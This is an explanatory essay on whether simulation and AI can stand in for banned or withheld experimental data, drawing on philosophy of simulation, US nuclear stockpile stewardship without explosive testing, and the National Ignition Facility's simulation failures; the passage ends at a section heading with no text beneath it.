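# Whether AI simulation can substitute for experimental data that is withheld or banned

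## Simulation, calibration and missing data

A computer simulation calculates how a system behaves, using equations, patterns learned from data, or both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using simulations just after the Second World War, and the method has since spread through the natural and social sciences, engineering and medicine. Researchers often use simulations to estimate what an experiment would show when they cannot run it or see its results. Usually this is because the system is too large, too slow or too expensive to experiment on, but sometimes a law forbids the experiment, or someone has run it and withheld the results.

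A government that has stopped testing its nuclear warheads wants simulations good enough to show that the warheads still work. People who worry about dangerous technology, including AI systems that could help someone build a weapon, hope that simulation can't replace missing experimental results, so that anyone without the data reaches the dangerous capability later or never. This slowing effect is the data brake. It would be weak if public knowledge and a large computer were enough to reproduce the missing results.

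### How results come to be missing

A law, treaty or moratorium may forbid an experiment, in which case the results do not exist. The United States, for example, entered a moratorium on explosive nuclear testing in 1992, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). In other cases the results exist, but a government has classified them, or they remain unpublished in a company's files or a laboratory notebook, perhaps because the experiment failed. In the newest case, called data exclusion, a developer can remove a class of hazardous material from an AI model's training data, so that the model lacks results that may be available in any good library.

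Withheld data are results that exist but are classified, unpublished or excluded, while banned data are results that don't exist because a ban prevented them. A modeller without access can't check a simulation against either, but someone who holds withheld data can compare a prediction with the real result. This is a demanding test because the modeller never saw the answer. Researchers can also set up such a test deliberately, for instance by removing known storms from a weather model's training data and then running forecasts of them. A prediction about a banned experiment cannot be checked until somebody breaks the ban or finds a permitted experiment that is similar enough to test it.

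Real cases mix these types. A country may hold classified results from before a ban and have none from after it, so its own modellers lack only the later data, while foreign modellers lack both.

Modellers can sometimes work out a missing measurement from other things they know. Astronomers, for example, can predict the times of next year's eclipses from the law of gravity and the current positions and motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. How much a missing measurement matters depends on what else the modellers know and how they build that knowledge into the simulation.

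### What goes into a simulation

A weather simulation starts from laws that physicists trust, such as the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a moving fluid. The equations for these laws describe the air at every point and instant, but in most cases nobody can solve them exactly. Programmers therefore divide the air into cells and time into steps, and the computer calculates approximate values for each cell at each step. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with a simpler formula containing numbers that the basic laws do not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that considerations from outside both mathematics and theory can determine those numbers.

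Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, writes that people who simulate fluids rely on theory, physical intuition and computing tricks that have worked before. An example of physical intuition is the assumption that a river's flow never strays far from a steady state. One of the tricks is artificial viscosity, which treats a fluid as much stickier than it really is so that the simulation can handle shock waves on its grid. Modellers know this is false, but they use it because the results have tended to be right.

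Reuters Events' *Simulations help drive innovation, but real-world data still key for nuclear*, which draws on interviews at US national laboratories, reports that engineers can predict with high confidence how neutrons travel through a reactor, but predict coolant flow less well and the behaviour of fuels and structural materials least well. Kemal Pasamehmetoglu of Idaho National Laboratory said in the article that simulations make test data more valuable but cannot replace a test reactor. He was not a neutral source, because he was running a project to build one and Congress had just cut its funding. But Hussein Khalil of Argonne National Laboratory also described the difficulty with materials, saying that researchers had made progress in calculating their properties from quantum mechanics but were "not there yet".

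### Calibration and validation

When theory doesn't determine a number in a model, the number has to come from measurements. Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain parts until its output matches measurements. Validation means checking the model's predictions against measurements not used to build or adjust it. Verification means checking whether the computer has solved the chosen equations accurately. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that engineers can verify a program with high confidence and that validation is the bottleneck.

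Modellers often blur the line between calibration and validation. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes a procedure that some hydrologists recommended. The modeller splits the data in two, tunes the model to the first half, runs it against the second half and, if the two agree, declares success. Usually they do not agree, so the modeller tunes the model again, which turns the second half into calibration data as well. The paper describes such a model as having "forced empirical adequacy", meaning that it fits the data because the modeller adjusted it to fit.

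The article gives other reasons to distrust a model's fit to past data. Very different models can produce the same output, in which case the data can't distinguish between them. Two errors in a model can cancel out, making it look correct. An error in the inputs can be too small to notice over the years on record but grow large over a longer period. These are points of logic, but the article also cites a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared old models' forecasts with what had happened since. None of the models had predicted accurately, and in several cases the modellers had calibrated on short runs of data that missed much of the range of natural conditions. Five studies from one field cannot establish a general failure rate, but they do show that a model can match past data well and still forecast badly.

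Oreskes and colleagues would drop the word "validation" because it suggests that a model has been shown to be true. Rykiel (1996) found that modellers disagreed about validation, with some calling it essential and others impossible. Much of that disagreement is about the word. Modellers can compare a prediction with fresh measurements whatever they call the comparison, and a match should raise confidence in the model without proving it true. How much it should raise confidence depends on where the measurements come from.

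### A spring, measured to 3 cm

Suppose a student measures the force F, in newtons, needed to stretch a spring by x centimetres, up to 3 cm, with an instrument accurate to about 1 percent. The readings fit F = x and F = x + 0.001x³ equally well. The second law describes a spring that stiffens as it stretches. At 3 cm the two laws give 3 and 3.027 newtons, a difference of 0.9 percent, and they differ by less at shorter stretches.

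At 30 cm, the first law gives a force of 30 newtons and the second gives 30 + 0.001 × 27,000, or 57 newtons. Stretching the spring ten times as far multiplies the cubic term by a thousand, so a term too small to detect at 3 cm supplies nearly half the force at 30 cm. The table also includes a third law.

| Stretch | F = x | F = x + 0.001x³ | F = x + 0.001x³ + 0.000001x⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
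| 10 cm | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 30 cm | 30 | 57 | 81 |

Predicting the force at 30 cm from readings that stop at 3 cm is extrapolation, which means predicting for conditions outside the range of the data. Ordinary validation would not show whether such a prediction is wrong. If the student held back the reading at 2 cm, calibrated on the rest and then checked, every law in the table would pass, because the held-back reading comes from the same narrow range. The National Academies report describes a similar limit in US warhead codes, which depend on calibration with old test data and are not predictive outside the range of that data.

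One measurement further out, at 10 cm, would help a great deal. The first two laws give 10 and 11 newtons there, and the student's instrument can easily tell those apart. If those were the only candidates, the student could then calculate the force at 30 cm without measuring it. But the third law agrees with the second to within 1 percent at 10 cm, and at 30 cm it gives 81 newtons where the second gives 57. A reading at 10 cm therefore rules out the straight line but leaves both other laws possible. To decide among all conceivable laws, the student has to measure at 30 cm.

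The other solution is to use a known law. Suppose the physics of the metal shows that the force must have the form F = kx + ax³, with no further terms. Readings at 1 cm and 3 cm are then enough to calculate k and a, but they must be precise. With independent errors of 1 percent in each reading, the calculated force at 30 cm is uncertain by nearly ±50 newtons, which makes it useless. With errors of 0.1 percent, the uncertainty falls to about ±5 newtons. Theory can therefore let people replace a measurement they can't make with more precise versions of those they can, but only where the law holds. A real spring deforms permanently or snaps if pulled far enough, and it may be impossible to tell from readings up to 3 cm where that will happen.

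### Learned copies, and what AI adds

Detailed simulations can take days on a large computer, so researchers often build a surrogate model, which is a fast approximation of the simulation. They run the simulation many times with different inputs, record the outputs, and train a neural network or another statistical model to predict the outputs from the inputs. The National Academies describe a similar practice, in which detailed simulations generate data for simpler "reduced-order" models that engineers can run quickly and often.

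A surrogate inherits the errors of the simulation that trained it. If the student's simulation uses F = x but the real spring follows the cubic law, a surrogate trained on ten thousand runs covering extensions up to 30 cm will predict a force of 30 newtons at 30 cm, when the true force is 57. Ten million runs would not help, because each run repeats the same mistake. The surrogate may also add errors of its own in copying the simulation, especially for inputs unlike those in its training runs. Comparing the surrogate with the simulation can reveal these copying errors, but checking the physics requires measurements of a real spring.

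AI can speed up simulation in other ways. Climate researchers have tried replacing hand-made formulas for clouds with neural networks, and machine learning can search a range of plausible models with less computation than repeated simulation. For the spring, such a search might find thousands of laws that fit the readings up to 3 cm. The student would then have a much better idea of how far these laws disagree at 30 cm, but would be no closer to knowing which one is correct.

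A learned model does bring in facts about the world when it trains on real measurements. A network trained on force readings from a thousand other springs, some of them stretched to 30 cm, might predict this one well. But those facts come from experiments on the other springs, and the prediction assumes that this spring is similar to them. That assumption needs justification, which faster computing does not provide.

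Calculation can teach people something new. *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* (Roush, 2017) points out that a set of assumptions can contain information that nobody knows. If public data and known laws already fix an answer, a fast enough computer or a capable enough AI system may reach it even though nobody has published it. If they leave several answers open, more speed will produce those answers sooner but won't determine which is correct.

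### The dispute over experiment and simulation

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether an experiment has an authority that a simulation of the same thing must lack. The traditional argument that it does is that an experimenter works with the thing itself, while a simulator works only with a model. Winsberg replies that experimenters also use stand-ins. Mendel grew peas to learn about heredity in general. To study jets of gas near a black hole, one physicist might send shock waves through a tank of fluid and another might program a computer. Both need to argue that their stand-in behaves like the real jets.

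Some philosophers answered that the tank at least contains fluid, and that sharing the target's material gives the experiment an advantage over a simulation. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter*, disputed this, arguing that relevant similarity matters instead and that a simulation can have it too. Winsberg gives an example that is awkward for the first view. Engineers simulate silicon devices on computers with silicon processors. The shared material makes no difference, since the program would run just as well on a gallium arsenide processor.

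The solar system is the best counterexample to the idea that experiments are inherently superior to simulations. Winsberg argues that a simulation that carefully calculates orbits from Newton's laws gives better grounds for conclusions about the planets than almost any experiment one could imagine, because our ability to model them is virtually beyond doubt. A study's reliability depends on the quality of the background knowledge and the skill of the people using it. Emily Parke also denies that experiments in general support stronger inferences than simulations, or that only experiments can surprise. Winsberg does grant experiments a different kind of priority, because scientists trust their principles for building models only because a long history of experiment and observation supports them, and a simulation that assumes a theory cannot ordinarily test it.

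An excellent simulation will beat a poor experiment, so Roush defends experiment by comparing the two methods when the question, the background knowledge and the investigators' skill are equal. In Roush's example, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden shot alpha particles (helium atoms stripped of their electrons) at very thin gold foil in 1909 and found that some came almost straight back. Nobody knew then how positive charge was arranged inside an atom, but the two experimenters did not need to know, because the actual arrangement in the gold atoms determined how the particles were deflected.

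A simulation based on what was known in 1909 would need an assumption about how the charge is arranged in the atom, even with unlimited computing power. Spreading the charge evenly through the atom would produce one pattern of deflections, and packing it into a nucleus would produce another. Running both simulations would not show which pattern occurs in gold. Roush concludes that simulation is "always one step behind".

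The conclusion holds under two conditions. First, the answer must depend on some unknown feature, and the experimenter must be able to read the result without knowing that feature. Second, the sample must be of the same kind as the target with respect to that feature. Any piece of gold can represent all gold, but mice can represent people only on some questions. The second condition matters a great deal to anyone working under a ban, because the experiments that remain legal often use stand-ins. Where no unknown feature affects the answer, Roush accepts that a simulation is just as good as an experiment.

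Roush and Winsberg therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Planetary orbits have no unknown feature large enough to matter for ordinary purposes, but gold foil in 1909 did have one. The student's spring is like the gold foil until somebody establishes the form of its law, because a real spring pulled to 30 cm resists with its full stiffness, cubic term included, while the program has only the terms its author wrote down. The strictly logical part of Oreskes and colleagues' argument matters less here than it first appears to. They hold that agreement with data can never verify a model, but they also hold that nobody can ever verify any scientific hypothesis, which would include Newton's laws, on which eclipse predictions rest. Their evidence about repeated tuning and failed forecasts matters more, because it concerns models whose makers had to fill in much that they did not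 know.

A modeller may have all the knowledge needed to answer a question but be unable to show it. Roush distinguishes having enough knowledge from knowing that one has it, and observes that an experiment on the same question can give an independent check. A ban removes that check, but researchers can partly compensate by comparing the simulation with everything they can still measure. When Roush wrote, people who simulated protein folding were doing this. Their programs produced atom-by-atom intermediate shapes that no instrument could follow, so they judged the programs by measurable quantities, such as the final folded structure and the rate of folding. Each match made a serious error in the assumed forces less likely, but the intermediate shapes themselves remained unobserved.

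Roush uses smallpox as an example of a choice about whether to give up such checks permanently. Since the disease was eradicated in 1980, there have been repeated proposals to destroy the last official stocks of the virus. Studies by the World Health Organization and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences identified medically useful research that destroying the stocks would make impossible, because scientists do not know enough about the virus to get the answers by simulation. Roush argues that giving up an experiment means losing knowledge, and that simulation cannot replace that knowledge as long as something unknown about the virus affects the answer. Roush does not argue that every such experiment should go ahead, and says that countries should not detonate nuclear weapons after signing a test ban.

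## Maintaining US warheads without explosive tests

The United States exploded about 1,000 nuclear devices before the end of 1992 and has exploded none since. According to Betz's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*, President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a nine-month moratorium that year. Later presidents kept it in force. The warheads were designed to last 10 to 15 years, and some were already decades old. Their designers had relied more on explosive tests than on theory, so they did not fully understand the physics of weapons they now had to vouch for without testing.

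The weapons laboratories and the military wanted to resume testing, while others wanted a permanent ban. Victor Reis, who took charge of defence research at the Department of Energy in 1993, proposed a compromise. He argued that after 1,000 explosions scientists would learn little about the existing weapons from a few more, and that the country needed a programme challenging enough to keep its weapons scientists the best in the world. Spending would stay at roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a year, as it had been during testing. Congress established the programme, called stockpile stewardship, in the defence act for fiscal year 1994, according to the Department of Energy (2015). In August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a treaty banning all tests with any nuclear yield.

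Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory at the time, told Betz that the weapon designers, who had to make the programme work, were "extremely skeptical, even to the point of being very negative".

### What replaced the tests

Reis and the laboratories estimated that they first needed computers about 10,000 times faster than any that existed. The Department of Energy began paying for them in 1995, and within a year Intel had built one that did a trillion calculations per second. The programme's current machine, El Capitan, has a peak speed 1.8 million times higher.

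Computing was always meant to be combined with physical experiments. Bob Webster, who ran the weapons programme at Los Alamos, told Betz that the laboratories would still need experiments to supply measured values for the simulations and to check the results. Some are subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction and so produce no nuclear yield. Others test non-nuclear materials and components. The laboratories also kept the records of past explosive tests, which they can keep reanalysing, though no new ones are being added.

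Each year the directors of the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, write to the Secretary of Energy to say whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing. The commander of US nuclear forces makes a separate assessment. So far none of them has asked for a test.

### Better understood, and still tied to old data

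The National Academies found in 2023 that the warhead codes still depend on old test data and are not predictive outside its range. The committee added that a change in a weapon's design, manufacture or even age might invalidate the calibrated methods. Even without a deliberate redesign, warheads inevitably come to differ from the ones that were tested, because suppliers have stopped making some of the original materials, factories have altered their processes, and parts age.

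Officials describe the state of knowledge much more positively. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the stockpile. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), he told a House subcommittee that the research programme had provided "an unmatched understanding" of the weapons. *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), published by Livermore and written by George Miller, a former director of the laboratory, goes further and claims a much deeper understanding of their performance than ever before, including during the years of testing.

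Both accounts can be right, because understanding weapons that were tested is different from predicting weapons that were not. In the testing era, Miller writes, modellers had to tune their codes to individual tests, and they often needed different settings for different tests within one family of designs. That is a bad sign in any model, just as it would be if the student in the previous section had to change the spring's stiffness for every new reading. Today, according to Miller, one code can match all the tests in a broad category of warheads, often without much retuning, because laboratory measurements have replaced many of the numbers that modellers used to adjust. A model with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to match many old results by luck, so the same test archive now provides a stricter check than it did in 1992.

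Researchers have also used the archive to answer questions since the tests stopped. From the 1960s onwards, Livermore's simulations of past explosions appeared to violate the conservation of energy, and for decades nobody could find the error. Miller counts the eventual solution, which came through better theory, better simulation and laboratory experiments, among the programme's main achievements.

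None of this extends the range of the archive of past nuclear tests. Miller writes that the approach is valid as long as changes to a weapon "are well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave enough margin. Miller also concedes that no single approach to simulation can yet describe the whole archive. Miller and the National Academies agree about where the codes stop being trustworthy but disagree about how much tuning the codes still need, and the evidence that would settle that disagreement is classified.

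The questions have also become easier. For most of the testing era, designers wanted to know whether a new concept would work. Since 1992 they have mostly asked whether an old weapon still works after ageing and repair. Miller compares the refurbished warheads to a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. Thirty years of success with such questions is good evidence that simulation can predict the effects of small changes to a tested design, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for large ones.

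That distinction is about to matter more. In *NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams Remarks at SW21*, posted in May 2026, Williams (2026) called stewardship a tremendous success but declared that the era of "primarily emphasizing" it was over. The NNSA will put production first, and one of its teams aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. Miller says the designs now under consideration are new in some details but still within a well-tested "design space". Outsiders cannot check whether that holds for everything the NNSA builds next, but if it does, the archive will still cover those designs.

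### Ageing

The archive cannot directly show whether aged warheads still work, even if their designs never change. Miller acknowledges that nobody has exploded any of the stockpiled weapons in their present aged state. The main worry is plutonium, whose radioactive decay slowly damages it. Betz reports that a major 2007 assessment put the life of warhead plutonium at 85 to 100 years, and that Hecker, who had led some of the research, disagreed with its conclusions.

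The most recent public assessment is *Plutonium Aging* (2026) by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Tests before 2010 showed no decline in the properties that matter, but researchers have since seen some effects of ageing, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. The changes are gradual, and JASON found that they do not call present performance into question. But it also concluded that predicting later ageing reliably will require further experiments as well as computation and theory. It urged the NNSA to run a delayed series of subcritical experiments before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

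JASON was wary of searching old records statistically for signs of ageing. It called some analyses of this kind "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when they use historical data collected for other purposes. Even with an archive of 1,000 tests, the data's value for a new question depends on whether the original experimenters varied and recorded the relevant factors.

Permitted experiments provide much of the evidence about how plutonium ages. Researchers can directly measure the difference between old and new plutonium, but they still have to calculate how that difference would affect a complete weapon.

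### Margin divided by uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have used a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties to help decide whether the evidence is good enough. The margin is the gap between the best estimate of a component's performance and the minimum it must achieve. The uncertainty is how far off that gap could be. Dividing the margin by the uncertainty gives a measure of confidence. The National Academies reviewed the framework in 2009 and likened it to the safety margins used throughout engineering.

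Suppose a cable must hold 100 tonnes and engineers predict that it will hold 120. The margin is 20 tonnes. If the prediction could be wrong by 8 tonnes either way, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5, and even the low end of the range, 112 tonnes, is well above the requirement. Now suppose the cable has hung in sea air for forty years, and the engineers have only ever broken new samples. Their best estimate may still be 120 tonnes, but it could be wrong by 25. The ratio falls to 0.8, and the low end of the range is 95 tonnes, so the engineers can no longer be confident that the cable will hold 100 tonnes, even though they have found nothing wrong with it.

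| Cable | Best estimate | Margin over 100 tonnes | Uncertainty | Ratio | Low end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 120 t | 20 t | 8 t | 2.5 | 112 t |
| After forty years | 120 t | 20 t | 25 t | 0.8 | 95 t |
| Thicker replacement, never tested | 150 t | 50 t | 30 t | 1.7 | 120 t |

The engineers could reduce the uncertainty by pulling apart strands from the old cable in a laboratory. They could also fit a thicker cable. As the last row of the table shows, this increases the uncertainty, because the thicker cable is a new design, but it increases the margin by more.

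Miller reports that the weapons programme increases margins at every opportunity. In 2007 the NNSA tried to do this for a whole warhead. It chose a replacement design that would draw on tested weapons without copying any of them, and would have margins large enough for the laboratories to certify it without an explosive test. Congress refused to fund the design for fiscal year 2008 and paid for more work on certification methods instead, so nobody found out whether the laboratories could have certified it.

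The National Academies judged the framework "sound and valuable", but set out conditions that are hard to meet. Analysts must identify every way in which the system can fail. If they overlook the clamp at the end of the cable, the cable's ratio will still be 2.5 even when the clamp is about to give way. They must also allow for interactions, since a part that barely works may make it harder for the next one to work. In a simple case they can add the separate uncertainties, but in a complicated system that sum may be wrong.

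Los Alamos and Livermore cannot test complete systems, so they rely heavily on codes to estimate both the margin and the uncertainty. This introduces some circularity, because a code that is missing something may both overstate the margin and understate the uncertainty. The National Academies recommended that the laboratories estimate uncertainties with different codes and compare them. That would expose some errors, but not those that the codes share, and shared errors are a real possibility when the codes' makers have calibrated them to the same tests.

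### The case that codes cannot replace tests

David Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz, both retired fellows of Los Alamos, argued in a 2017 critique that any programme without a proven way to reveal that a system does not work carries an uncontrolled risk. For the stockpile, in their view, the risk is that the experts' expectations are badly wrong, and the only proven way to find out is to explode a weapon. Their main example is the National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory where experiments on the full system contradicted years of confident predictions from simulations.

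They consider a calibrated code at best partially validated, because its makers had to calibrate it after some of its predictions failed. Only further experiments can show whether the code will stay accurate when conditions change.

Others argue that explosive tests are needed. In *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (2025), Mark Schneider likens stewardship in most instances to putting new aircraft into service without flying them. He also calls the certification process "a quasi-political exercise" and argues that the laboratories have acquired vested interests. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, wrote in 2024 that new weapons need to be tested in the real world, "not just by using computer models" (quoted in Liang, *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*, 2025).

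Miller wrote the Livermore report as a reply to Schneider, and it bases its argument on how the United States used to test. The country never exploded enough weapons of any one type to calculate a failure rate, and it almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way it was meant to be used. Instruments recorded little of what happened inside a device, so designers had to use simulations and other experiments to work out why it had behaved as it did. Certification therefore always depended on expert judgement of all the evidence, and explosive tests were often not the most important part of that evidence. Miller adds that the risks identified so far have all been minimal, and that experts judged another explosive test would not reduce them much.

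This answers the comparison with aircraft well, but it is a weaker answer to Sharp and Wood-Schultz, whose argument does not depend on tests producing statistics. A single test in which a weapon fell far short of its predicted performance would expose a mistake that nobody had thought to look for. If the old tests were few, compromised and poorly instrumented, as Miller says, that also weakens the case for relying on the laboratories' codes, which are now checked against data from those tests.

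The programme has a good record, but it does not resolve the dispute. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) described ten years of major successes in finding and fixing problems in the stockpile, and took them as a sign that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests. Physics Today's *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* describes a review that found no evidence that accumulated changes had made failure more likely. These findings are strong evidence against any claim that the weapons are decaying unnoticed. But they concern problems that the programme can detect, and Sharp and Wood-Schultz are worried about those it cannot, although they can point to no such failure in the stockpile.

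The technical argument leaves a risk of unknown size, and people who agree about the physics can still disagree about whether that risk justifies a test. Hecker told the Senate in 1987 that nuclear tests were "indispensable" to design and that the laboratories would need them for as long as they were responsible for deployed weapons. In the title of a November 2025 article, cited in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2025), he warned that America has the most to lose from restarting tests. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a US test would probably lead other countries to test, and, as Senator Jacky Rosen argued at Williams's confirmation hearing, China and Russia have more to learn from explosions because their simulations are less advanced.

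The government's technical advice has not changed. Williams told that hearing in April 2025 that he "would not advise testing". Later that year President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes the confusion over whether he meant explosions or missile flights. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said explosive testing was not needed, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could order it for other reasons (Salem, 2026, *Wright*).

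### AI in the weapons laboratories

The NNSA's computing programme set out its plans for AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), which it posted in March 2024. A learned model may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, but the laboratories have data from relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests. The strategy proposes adding the output of existing simulations to the training data. Training on this output can produce surrogates that, according to the strategy, run up to a thousand times faster than the simulations they copy, with little loss of accuracy. However, it cannot correct the physics in those simulations, for the reason given in the previous section.

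Ahrens and colleagues wrote that, until researchers solve problems of trust, the laboratories should either restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a person in the loop for decisions with grave consequences. In 2023, the National Academies similarly expected AI to "complement rather than replace" simulations based on physics. AI has improved enormously since then, so neither document is a reliable guide to what today's systems can do, but the shortage of full-scale test data has not changed.

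In one published project, AI helped design an experiment but did not replace it. *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) describes how about 50 people at Los Alamos used machine learning to look for errors in the standard tables of nuclear measurements that many simulations use. Specialists had been adjusting these tables by hand to fit particular experiments, and an adjustment that helped with one experiment could cause an error in another. The software flagged a suspect group of entries, and a second AI method proposed an experiment to improve them. The team carried it out in early 2023. The new data reduced the errors and showed that the tables had overstated one quantity by more than 10 percent. The team thinks such methods could cut the time needed to produce new tables from ten years to three.

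The laboratories began using general-purpose models soon afterwards. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August the machine had moved to a classified network and was running the o3 model for researchers from all the NNSA laboratories. In January 2026 the NNSA hired Amazon to connect its cloud and AI services to the laboratories' own supercomputers. Williams said in 2026 that the NNSA would spend $600 million on AI that year, and that all its AI work would go through the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for AI in science.

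The same agency still pays for experiments. For fiscal year 2027, Williams asked Congress for $910 million for simulation and computing and $1.5 billion for the programme that runs experiments on the stockpile and is building two new test beds for subcritical work in Nevada. Budgets reflect politics as well as science, and buildings cost more than software, but the request still suggests that the agency does not believe it can calculate everything it needs to know, even with the best codes and one of the world's fastest computers.

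The US weapons laboratories also have an archive of classified data, including records of past explosive tests. Ahrens and colleagues planned to extend general AI models with classified weapons data, and to tune them on such data to make an assistant for designers. A surrogate model at these laboratories can benefit from the old tests without training on the test records, because it learns from simulations that the tests helped to calibrate. Staff can also compare these systems' answers with classified results and with the judgement of colleagues who have spent their careers on the subject.

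A model trained only on public data has none of those advantages. If AI helps the laboratories to certify a warhead or design a new one, that will show what AI can do with the results of 1,000 explosions, but it will be very little evidence of what AI could do without them. The laboratories are unusually well placed to measure the difference, because they could give the same problem to a model with the archive and a model without it, then check both against the record. Ahrens and colleagues do not propose this comparison.

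## The fusion experiment that simulations got wrong, then right

Sharp and Wood-Schultz's main example of simulations that failed comes from the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Scientists use the laser to try to ignite a tiny quantity of hydrogen fuel. Their simulations indicated that the fuel would ignite, but the attempts from 2010 to 2012 failed. Ten years later, a forecast that combined simulations with machine learning gave a new attempt about an even chance of success, and the fuel ignited. No ban covers these experiments and the laboratory has published many of the results, so outsiders can check the predictions, which they cannot do for warheads.

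The laser's 192 beams heat a small cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and some of the nuclei fuse. Each fusion releases a neutron and an alpha particle, and the alpha particle can heat the fuel around it and set off more fusion. If this self-heating exceeds the energy losses, the fuel ignites. The National Academy of Sciences defines ignition as fusion releasing more energy than the laser delivered to the target. The facility as a whole still uses more energy than it produces. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that firing the laser took about 300 megajoules from the power grid, more than a hundred times what reached the target.

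When the United States decided to build the facility, nobody had produced these conditions in a laboratory. A National Academies review from before construction noted that no existing machine could drive a capsule to ignition. The Department of Energy based its decision to proceed partly on extrapolation from experiments on those machines. Livermore's earlier laser, Nova, delivered 120 kilojoules, and the new one would deliver 1.8 megajoules, fifteen times as much, so the extrapolation had to rely on simulations.

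### Two years without ignition

Officials scheduled the National Ignition Campaign, a two-year effort that ended in September 2012, on the assumption that simulation codes would be a good guide. In May 2012 the government asked outside experts to review the campaign's progress. The Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), published that July, reports that state-of-the-art codes had predicted the targets would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. On the campaign's scale, 1 corresponded to a megajoule of fusion energy and 0.3 to 0.5 to significant self-heating, but the experiments had reached 0.1. The review concluded that the codes had "a significant lack of fidelity" and were of limited use in choosing what to try next.

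The reviewers praised the laser, the targets and the measuring instruments, and did not blame them for the results. The X-rays had driven the capsule inwards more slowly than the codes predicted, and capsule material had contaminated the fuel under milder conditions than expected. To match the measured implosions, modellers had to apply an ad hoc correction of up to 60 percent to the X-rays striking the capsule. Shortly before the review, a better description of how the capsule material responds to pressure cut that correction to about 20 percent. Much of the original correction had apparently compensated for an error in the earlier description of the material.

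Christopher Deeney, a senior official in the stewardship programme, conceded that the campaign would have succeeded if the codes had been accurate. But he told *Physics Today* (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, 2012) that the failure raised no immediate concern about the stockpile, because the laboratories could benchmark their weapon codes against many past nuclear tests. There were no comparable results for the fusion codes. The distinction is fair, though according to the same article the facility's express purpose was to validate the weapon codes. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2010 report by Congress's auditors, had warned that a continued failure to reach ignition might eventually reduce confidence in the data behind warhead certification.

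That November, *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark, Hinkel and colleagues, 2012) compared the experiments with two-dimensional simulations of the whole process. The measured fusion output was usually five to ten times lower than the simulated output, although most other measured quantities agreed well. Checking the codes only against those other quantities would have made them seem reliable.

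The team then tried to close the gap by simulating individual shots after they were fired. They put in the measured roughness of each capsule and adjusted the X-rays until the simulated implosion moved as the real one had, but the simulated fusion output still differed substantially from the measured output. Clark and colleagues warned that the adjusted X-rays did not accurately represent conditions inside the cylinder, and that various other adjustments could also match the data to some degree.

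Part of the explanation was the support that held the capsule in place. In 2012 their simulations had indicated that it had a very minor effect on the implosion's final shape. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces pages from a 2016 paper in which Clark's group found that the support was the largest single disturbance in a shot from March 2012. By itself, it cut the simulated output by a factor of 15. With all the known flaws included, a three-dimensional simulation came within about 40 percent of the measured output. In a 2013 shot with a different design, uneven X-rays mattered more than the support, so a correction based only on the first shot would have misled anyone designing the second.

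A government review in May 2016 found that the codes were "not capturing the necessary physics" to predict ignition with confidence, according to FYI's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016). The review also blamed poor management and questioned whether the facility could reach ignition at all in its existing configuration. Stephen Bodner, who had once run the Naval Research Laboratory's laser fusion programme, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent the necessary implosions, and he said the review proved him right. His prediction looked wrong six years later, when the facility reached ignition. David Crandall, who had helped oversee the facility for the government, thought the earlier failure had helped the weapons programme by making its scientists more cautious about extrapolating from old nuclear tests.

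### Nearly there, and then worse

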